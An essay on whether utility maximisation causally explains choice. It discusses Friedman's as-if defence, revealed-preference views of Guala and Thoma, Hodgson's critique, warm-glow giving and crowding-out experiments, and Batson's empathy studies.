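The orbitofrontal recordings support adaptation. If apple offers suddenly cover twice the range, an apple neuron fires half as much for each additional drop. A monkey that compared the raw firing of its apple and grape neurons would then undervalue apple. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't affect monkeys' preferences, so the model also needs a later stage that corrects for the adaptation. This correction also explains why, in the stimulation experiment, one extra spike adds more value to the juice with the wider range.

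The correction doesn't undermine the model's predictions about mistakes, since precision lost in the first stage can't be recovered later. But it matters for the model's more ambitious applications, such as Robson and Robalino's use of adaptation to explain why people might prefer rising wages. When outcomes keep improving, the thresholds lag behind them. With three thresholds, for example, the lag might give the four intervals probabilities of 22, 24, 26 and 28 per cent instead of 25 per cent each. Average utility would then be 1.6 instead of 1.5, and it would stay higher for as long as the improvement continued.

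They connect this to work by Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens on airline pilots and intercity bus drivers, whose pay rises with length of service. The usual explanation is that firms train workers and then pay them more to stay, but airlines often hire pilots who have already trained in the military, and bus drivers probably don't improve much after many years. The adaptive model offers another explanation if workers foresee how their utility will adjust and choose the wages with the highest average utility. If their brains correct for adaptation, as the monkeys' brains seem to, the extra 0.1 might never affect which job they take. Economists have long used models in which people compare their consumption with what they are used to, and these can produce a taste for rising income without any thresholds.

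Adaptation may also explain why good fortune stops making people happier, but only if people feel substantive utility as pleasure. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman thought that someone who moved to Los Angeles because of this expectation could be making a mistake. Robson and Samuelson reply that she may be choosing well, because one utility function can guide her decision to move and another, adjusted to California, can guide her decisions there. But on their account, the satisfaction she reports in Los Angeles is not the utility that made her move.

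## What a utility function explains if it is not a cause

Many economists don't take utility theory to be about minds or brains, so they wouldn't mind if nobody ever found utility in the brain. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this defence in a 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. He wrote that we can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player knows the laws of mechanics and solves the equations before he hits the ball. The player doesn't do this, but he is an expert only if his shots come out much as if he did. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge the assumption that firms maximise profits by whether it predicts what firms do.

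Friedman also had an evolutionary reason to expect good predictions. Firms that stray far from the most profitable course tend to lose money and close, while those that come near it grow, whatever method their managers use. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in 1950. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers who get far will be, even though none of them planned their route. Alchian was more cautious than Friedman about maximising, because a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one.

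Sidney Winter replied in 1964 that selection among firms has this effect only if firms keep the same way of making decisions for long enough and profitable firms expand. Even then, competition tests only how firms behave in the conditions they actually meet.

Suppose a bakery that charges P dollars for a cake sells 40 − P cakes a day, and each cake costs $20 to make. Its daily profit is (P − 20) × (40 − P), which is highest at a price of $30. One baker works this out. Another always adds 50 per cent to the cost, so he charges $30 too. Both make $100 a day, and competition doesn't favour either of them. If the cost of a cake then rises to $24, the first baker raises her price to $32 and makes $64. The second charges $36 and makes $48. An economist who assumed that both bakers maximised profits would have predicted the second baker's price correctly until the cost changed.

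If costs stay at $24, the second baker may eventually go out of business. But another baker, who always adds a third to the cost, would charge $32 and do as well as the one who calculates. So selection may replace one rule with another without favouring calculation.

### What the as-if defence gives up

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a more radical position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe it as the view that only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices have the same content. On this view, the theory that a forager compares values and the theory that it follows a list have the same content if they predict the same choices, and recordings from the forager's brain couldn't favour either one.

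Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them. Scientists also don't have to stick with the kinds of evidence they started with, since better instruments keep making new things observable. These are good objections to a general rule against studying what happens in people's heads. They don't show that every economist needs to study it, because someone who wants to know how a tax will affect steak sales may not care what the diners' mental processes are.

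Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, also use the example of the billiards player, and call maximisation "simply an analytical convenience". They imagine a woman, Alice, whose choices are consistent. She needn't be selfish or calculating, or choose what is good for her or gives her pleasure, and she isn't trying to maximise anything. In this sense, they write, the model "expresses but does not explain" preferences. To explain her preferences, they turn to psychology and theories of social evolution.

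This answers Hodgson by giving up the claim he attacks. If nothing inside Alice has to correspond to her utility function, its success in predicting her choices gives us no reason to think it causes them. An economist can defend utility maximisation as a convenient way of predicting choices, but this can't support the claim that evolution has made it their cause. Robson and Robalino don't rely on that defence, since their claim that utility is substantive could be false even if every prediction about choices came true.

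Hodgson (2015), in *A Trojan Horse for Sociology*, accuses Gintis and Helbing of shifting from one position to the other. They write that people "trade off" values such as honesty against material reward, and Hodgson takes this to suggest that people deliberate between conflicting motives. The accusation isn't conclusive, because economists also use "trade off" to describe a pattern in behaviour, such as when a shopper buys less steak and more fish each time the price of steak rises. But Helbing concedes in a reply that, without a theory that determines people's preferences, ideally in advance, rational choice theory is "pretty incomplete and of limited use". He believes such a theory is possible.

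### Two men in a pizzeria

Whether a utility function explains anything also depends on what a preference is. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala describes two men who go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed tonight. They behave the same way but have different preferences, so a preference can't simply be a piece of behaviour.

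One response is that preferences are mental states. In a 2012 book the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that a preference is a person's overall ranking of the options, reflecting everything that matters to her choice except her beliefs and what is possible. Dietrich and List also regard preferences as psychological states, as real as electrons. On this view, Tony's preference and his belief together cause him to go to Bella Napoli. We can test this by telling both men that Vesuvio is open, which should change Tony's plans but not Vincent's.

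A utility function can then describe the ranking in Tony's mind, which helps to cause his behaviour. But this ranking still isn't substantive utility, because Tony could rank the two pizzerias without having any quantity of neural activity that is greater for one than for the other. Dietrich and List reject the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

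*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that we can still treat preferences as patterns of choice. Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about people's minds, but only to describe the options those people are choosing between. Tony chose Bella Napoli from the restaurants he thought were open. Vesuvio wasn't one of them, so his choice didn't reveal a preference for Bella Napoli over Vesuvio.

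The same method deals with a case that Gintis and Helbing describe. Alice orders steak when the menu has only steak and fish, but fish when the menu also has lobster, because she thinks a restaurant that serves lobster probably has fresh fish. Her choices are consistent if we treat "fish that is probably fresh" and "fish that may not be fresh" as different options. But then we can no longer tell what someone has chosen by watching her. Tony and Vincent, for example, order in the same restaurant but have made different choices.

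If preferences are patterns, a utility function can explain a single choice by showing how it fits with many others. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) defends this kind of explanation, which unifies facts rather than naming their causes. One function might cover where Tony eats on weekdays, how far he will walk for a pizza, and what he does when Vesuvio raises its prices. Such an explanation is informative, but it wouldn't satisfy Hodgson, who asked for a cause.

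Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, goes further and argues that such patterns can also provide causal explanations when different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The crowds of shoppers discussed earlier give this some support. Their demand for steak fell when its relative price rose, whether they were choosing at random or buying what they always bought. A detailed description of one shopper's brain would not have explained why the whole crowd behaved as it did. But the cause that the crowds share in that example is the change in what they can afford, not a utility function.

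### Preferences as dispositions

Guala himself thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. When we call salt soluble, we mean that it has some property that makes it dissolve when we put it in water. We can know that salt is soluble without knowing any chemistry. Likewise, when we say that Tony prefers Vesuvio, we mean that something about him makes him go there, given certain beliefs and prices, but we don't specify what it is.

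In another of Guala's examples, Tony got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has refused pepperoni three times since. The first time, the thought of it made him feel sick. The second time, he didn't feel sick, but he remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he ordered something else out of habit. Guala thinks we can correctly say that Tony had the same preference on all three occasions, even though the mechanism was different each time.

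We can use that preference to predict what Tony will order, but not to work out how to change his mind. A drug against nausea might have worked the first time. The second time, we could have told him that the illness came from the salad. Neither would have done much to change the habit. By the standard set out at the start of this report, the disposition isn't itself a causal account of motivation, because it doesn't identify the internal state we would have to change.

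The difference can matter for policy as well. Suppose a hiring committee has three members, who rank the candidates as follows:

- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. A single buyer can have similar circular preferences if she compares three cars two at a time and picks whichever is better on two of comfort, speed and price. We might help the buyer by showing her a different way to weigh the cars. None of the committee's members is confused, so the committee needs a new voting rule instead.

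Guala's view has the advantage of covering committees and animals as well as people. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, give up a good shell less readily than a poor one. We can work out how much a crab values its shell by varying the shock, without deciding whether the crab has a mind. Guala also accepts that preferences don't explain everything. If an addict took the same amount of cocaine at any price, we would learn nothing about his habit by calling it a preference.

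Saying only that people choose steak because they are disposed to choose steak explains as little as the doctor in Molière's play does when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A utility function explains more if it predicts choices the person hasn't yet made. If Tony's past choices show that he values Vesuvio's pizza at $4 more than Bella Napoli's, he should switch when Vesuvio raises its price by $5 and stay when it raises it by $3.

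### Does maximising utility make an altruist selfish?

Hodgson thinks altruism would refute utility maximisation if economists hadn't redefined "altruism". Auguste Comte, who coined the word, used it to mean living for others. As *Altruism and morality* explains, philosophers generally allow that altruism can leave the altruist worse off. Helping may give her a "warm glow", a pleasant feeling that makes up for some of what she loses. But Hodgson argues that she will sometimes lose more utility than she gains, which a utility maximiser would never choose to do. Economists who describe generous people as maximising their utility are therefore treating altruists as egoists.

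The strength of this argument depends on which kind of utility Hodgson means. Suppose a diner gives her steak to a hungry stranger and goes without dinner. If utility is representational, giving the steak away has a higher utility than eating it only because she chose it. The number isn't a benefit to her. She can't choose the option with the lower number, but this is true by definition, so we can't infer her motives from it. This is how Gintis and Helbing can say that Alice maximises a function without being in any sense selfish.

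If utility is hedonic, Hodgson has a real objection. People who always did what they expected to enjoy most would never give away a steak if they expected that to make them feel worse overall, even counting the warm glow of giving. If anyone deliberately gives one away despite expecting to feel worse, the hedonic theory is false as a general account of choice.

Substantive utility lies between the two. On that view, the diner's neural activity for giving the steak away must usually have been stronger than the activity for eating it. But it may have been stronger because she noticed how hungry the stranger was, not because she looked forward to feeling good. Her utility would then be like most of her beliefs, which are hers but aren't about her.

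*Altruism and morality* also objects that moral judgements are meant to hold whatever anybody wants. Hodgson writes that most of us would refrain from murder even in a country where it went unpunished. A utility function can describe this by giving murder a very low number, but a stricter test is whether the behaviour responds to costs and benefits. Guala points out that moral commitments mainly make behaviour less sensitive to them, and that a theory of preferences fails only if the behaviour doesn't respond at all.

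Expected utility theory rules out some forms of absolute commitment. Suppose someone would rather go out to dinner than stay at home, and regards killing an innocent person as far worse than either. The theory requires her to accept dinner if the chance of killing someone is small enough. If she would refuse no matter how small the chance, no expected utility function fits her preferences. Most people aren't like this, since they drive to restaurants and accept a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. Hodgson could reply that morality forbids murder but not every risk of causing a death, and that people treat the prohibition on murder as absolute. He may be right, but showing this would take evidence about how people respond to very large temptations, which few people ever face.

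### A cost in offspring is not a motive

Hodgson also finds it awkward that some evolutionary economists say altruism lowers the altruist's fitness but raises its utility. But fitness and utility are different things, so one can rise while the other falls. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder is an altruist in the biologists' sense because it dies and its relatives benefit, whether or not it cares about them. A woman who chooses not to have children so she can spend her money on travel greatly reduces her fitness, but nobody would call her an altruist for it.

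Hodgson gives the example of a parent who dives into a river to save a drowning child. Suppose the parent has a 10 per cent risk of dying in the attempt, the child will certainly drown otherwise, and both could expect to have the same number of children in future. Parent and child share half their genes, so in the simplest model saving the child counts as half a life gained, and the risk to the parent counts as a tenth of a life lost. Selection therefore favours diving, although the parent is thinking about the child and not about genes.

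Selection can explain why parents feel as they do without making the feeling any less sincere. To find out whether someone's motive is altruistic, we have to know what she is trying to bring about.

### Two donors and a tax

A utility function can help with this if we restrict what it depends on. Suppose a donor has $100, and other people have given $20 to a charity. If she is a pure altruist, she cares how much the charity receives but not who gives it. We can represent her by a function that multiplies the money she keeps by the total the charity gets. If she gives g, she maximises

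(100 − g) × (20 + g).

The two factors always add up to 120, so their product is highest when they are equal. She gives $40, keeps $60, and the charity gets $60.

A warm-glow giver cares about her own act of giving. If she has $100 and gives g, she maximises (100 − g) × g, the money she keeps multiplied by her gift, so she gives $50.

Now the government takes $10 from the donor and passes it to the charity. The pure altruist maximises (90 − g) × (30 + g), so she gives $30. She has simply counted the tax as part of her gift. The warm-glow giver maximises (90 − g) × g and gives $45, because paying a tax doesn't feel like giving:

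| | Pure altruist | Warm-glow giver |
|---|---|---|
| Gift before the tax | $40 | $50 |
| Charity's total before the tax | $60 | $70 |
| Gift after the tax | $30 | $45 |
| Charity's total after the tax | $60 | $75 |

Economists call the fall in private gifts crowding out. The pure altruist cuts her gift by the full amount of the tax, and the warm-glow giver cuts hers by half that amount. If there were no tax and other people gave $30 instead of $20, the pure altruist would cut her gift from $40 to $35, while the warm-glow giver would still give $50.

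Both donors maximise a utility function, but only the second has anything like the self-regarding motive that Hodgson attributes to all maximisers. The distinction matters for policy, where Hodgson says economists need to understand motives. A government that wants the charity to have more money should expect the tax to help with one donor but not the other.

However, a donor's response to the tax can't show what the donor is thinking or feeling. Someone who always gives away half of what she has left after tax will also give $50 and then $45. She may have learned the rule from her parents and may get no glow from giving.

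### How much do people cut their gifts?

In most experiments, people seem to fall somewhere between the two donors. James Andreoni, who developed the theory of warm glow, reported in 1993 that compulsory contributions to a shared fund in a laboratory game reduced voluntary contributions by about 71 per cent of the compulsory amount. Gary Bolton and Elena Katok used a simpler design in 1998. One person could pass money to another, starting from a split of either $18 and $2 or $15 and $5. Pure altruists should reach the same final split from both starting points, which would offset the whole $3 difference. The givers offset roughly three-quarters of it.

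A donor with both motives would behave like this. Suppose her utility is the product of what she keeps, what the charity gets in total, and her own gift. With $20 from other people, the $10 tax reduces her gift from about $63.80 to $56.10, so crowding out is 77 per cent. With $200 from other people, her own gift hardly affects the total, and she gives mostly for the warm glow. The tax then reduces her gift from about $54.90 to $48.90, so crowding out is only 60 per cent.

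Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2017. Participants could give money to help a child whose home had been damaged in a fire, and the researchers varied how much the child would get from another source. Crowding out was smaller when the other source gave more, as predicted for people with both motives. But the effect was weak, and the researchers concluded that most of the giving came from concern for the child.

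Crowding out also depends on what people notice. In 2005, Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston used the $18 and $15 starting points with charities as the recipients. Crowding out was almost complete when they told participants that the charity's starting money came from a tax on them, but there was hardly any when they presented the same amounts without mentioning a tax. A warm glow from giving doesn't explain this difference very well, because the participants' own gifts cost them the same in both cases. More likely, people who weren't told about a tax didn't think of the charity's money as coming from them.

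So these experiments can provide evidence against a particular utility function without brain recordings. But they distinguish concern for the total from concern for one's own gift better than they distinguish altruism from self-interest. A donor whose function depends on the total might care about the child, or she might want the pleasure of knowing that the child is all right.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

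The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades trying to tell such motives apart. In his best-known experiment, published with colleagues in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine on a screen. They believed she was receiving electric shocks and finding them very unpleasant. The researchers then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

Some students could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while others would have to watch all ten if they didn't help. The researchers also gave each student a description of Elaine that made her seem either similar to the student or very different, in order to increase or reduce the student's empathy. There were 11 students in each group, and the proportions who offered to help were:

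| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

A student who only wants to stop feeling upset can do so by leaving. She should therefore help much less often when leaving is easy, as the students with less empathy did. If she wants Elaine to stop suffering, leaving does no good, since the shocks will continue whether or not she is watching. Nearly all the students with more empathy helped, even when they could easily have left.

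The less empathetic students behaved as if their utility function depended on how much suffering they would have to see, while the others behaved as if theirs depended on how much Elaine would suffer. This experiment comes closer than the tax experiments to a causal account of motivation, because the researchers tried to change an internal state, empathy, while keeping the options the same. But describing Elaine as similar to the students could have changed other things too, such as how much they liked her.

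Giving people an easy escape doesn't rule out every selfish explanation for helping, because someone who walks away may still feel guilty or sad afterwards. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported that people with more empathy helped less if they believed a drug had temporarily stopped their mood from changing, so that helping couldn't cheer them up. Batson's group then tested whether people help to improve their mood, and found that empathetic people helped just as much when they expected their mood to improve anyway.

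Another of the group's experiments, from 1988, resembles the comparison between the two donors. Participants expected a chance to save someone from shocks, but some then learned that the person wouldn't get any. Those with more empathy were about as pleased by this as they were when they had prevented the shocks themselves. People who help for the warm glow should have been disappointed to miss their chance.

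*Altruism and morality* cites Batson's work as evidence of genuine altruism, and adds that defenders of utility maximisation will just see it as evidence of "other-regarding" preferences. They can do that without exposing a fault in the representational notion, which never implied that people are selfish. The evidence does count against the claim that people help others only to feel better. But an egoist could suggest another hidden reward each time Batson's group ruled one out, and no finite series of experiments will rule out all of them.

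### Where the predictions come from

The predictions in these examples came mainly from the assumptions about whether the donor cares about the total or her own gift, and about how she weighs that against the money she keeps. Utility maximisation alone allows her to give any amount from nothing to $100. This fits Hodgson's complaint that the predictions come from added assumptions, which he also makes about Gintis's model in *Rationality versus program-based behavior*.

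In one of his examples, someone chooses $10 for certain over a 2 per cent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. An economist can explain this choice by a dislike of risk. As with the person who preferred $4 to $5, we can test the explanation if it has consequences for other choices. For example, if her utility is the square root of the amount won, she should be willing to exchange the gamble for as little as 40 cents, so if she turns down $5 for it, we have the wrong function.

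Economists may still pick their assumptions after seeing the choices. Gintis and Helbing answer that evolutionary theory can help supply those assumptions in advance, as it did in the foraging model.

The same approach can be applied to generosity. Suppose an animal has 10 units of food and a sister who has none. For each of them, the number of offspring is the square root of the food she eats. A sister's offspring carry half as many of the animal's genes as its own do, so in the simplest model selection favours an animal that maximises

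√(own food) + ½ × √(sister's food).

It should eat 8 units and give its sister 2. If the sister already has 1 unit, it should give her 1.2, and if she already has 2.5 or more, it should give her nothing. We derived these amounts without first watching any animal share.

In this example, the square root and the half come from the evolutionary assumptions, while maximisation determines how the gift changes with the sister's needs. An animal that followed the rule "give your sister a fifth of your food" would give the same amount as a maximiser when she had nothing, but it would still give her 2 units when she had plenty. So Hodgson is right that most of the content comes from the added assumptions, but wrong if he means that maximisation adds nothing to them.

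Hodgson prefers to attribute behaviour to programs, which are connected sets of rule-like dispositions that people inherit or acquire as habits. The biologist Ernst Mayr described goal-directed behaviour this way, and the economist Viktor Vanberg developed the idea into an alternative to rational choice. Hodgson notes with approval that Samuel Bowles and Gintis used agents with programmed dispositions, rather than the rational choice framework, to model how human dispositions and institutions evolved together.

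But programs need added assumptions just as much as utility functions do. We can write a program to produce any behaviour, including every pattern that a utility function can fit. If we can use evolutionary theory to predict which programs organisms will have, we can also use it to predict which utility functions will fit their behaviour.

Hodgson, in *Utility Maximization Is an Unfalsifiable and Inadequate Explanation of Human Behavior*, contrasts the theory with Darwinian explanations of particular traits, which evidence can refute. His example is the dispute over how far human cooperation evolved through genes and how far through culture. Such explanations are more specific, but researchers can also fit them to the facts afterwards. If people help their relatives, we can appeal to shared genes; if they help friends, to returned favours; and if they help strangers, to competition between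 groups. These explanations are informative only if we have independent evidence of who our ancestors lived with, how often they met the same people again, and how their groups competed.

Evolutionary theory doesn't yet give a clear answer in the donor's case. Ancestors who cared about their relatives' welfare may have left more descendants, so we might expect people to care about the total a charity receives. But a reputation for generosity may also have won ancestors more partners and allies, in which case we would expect people to care about their own gifts. Both kinds of selection could have operated, and we can't infer from either how much weight a modern donor gives to the total. We still need experiments like the ones with the tax to measure that.
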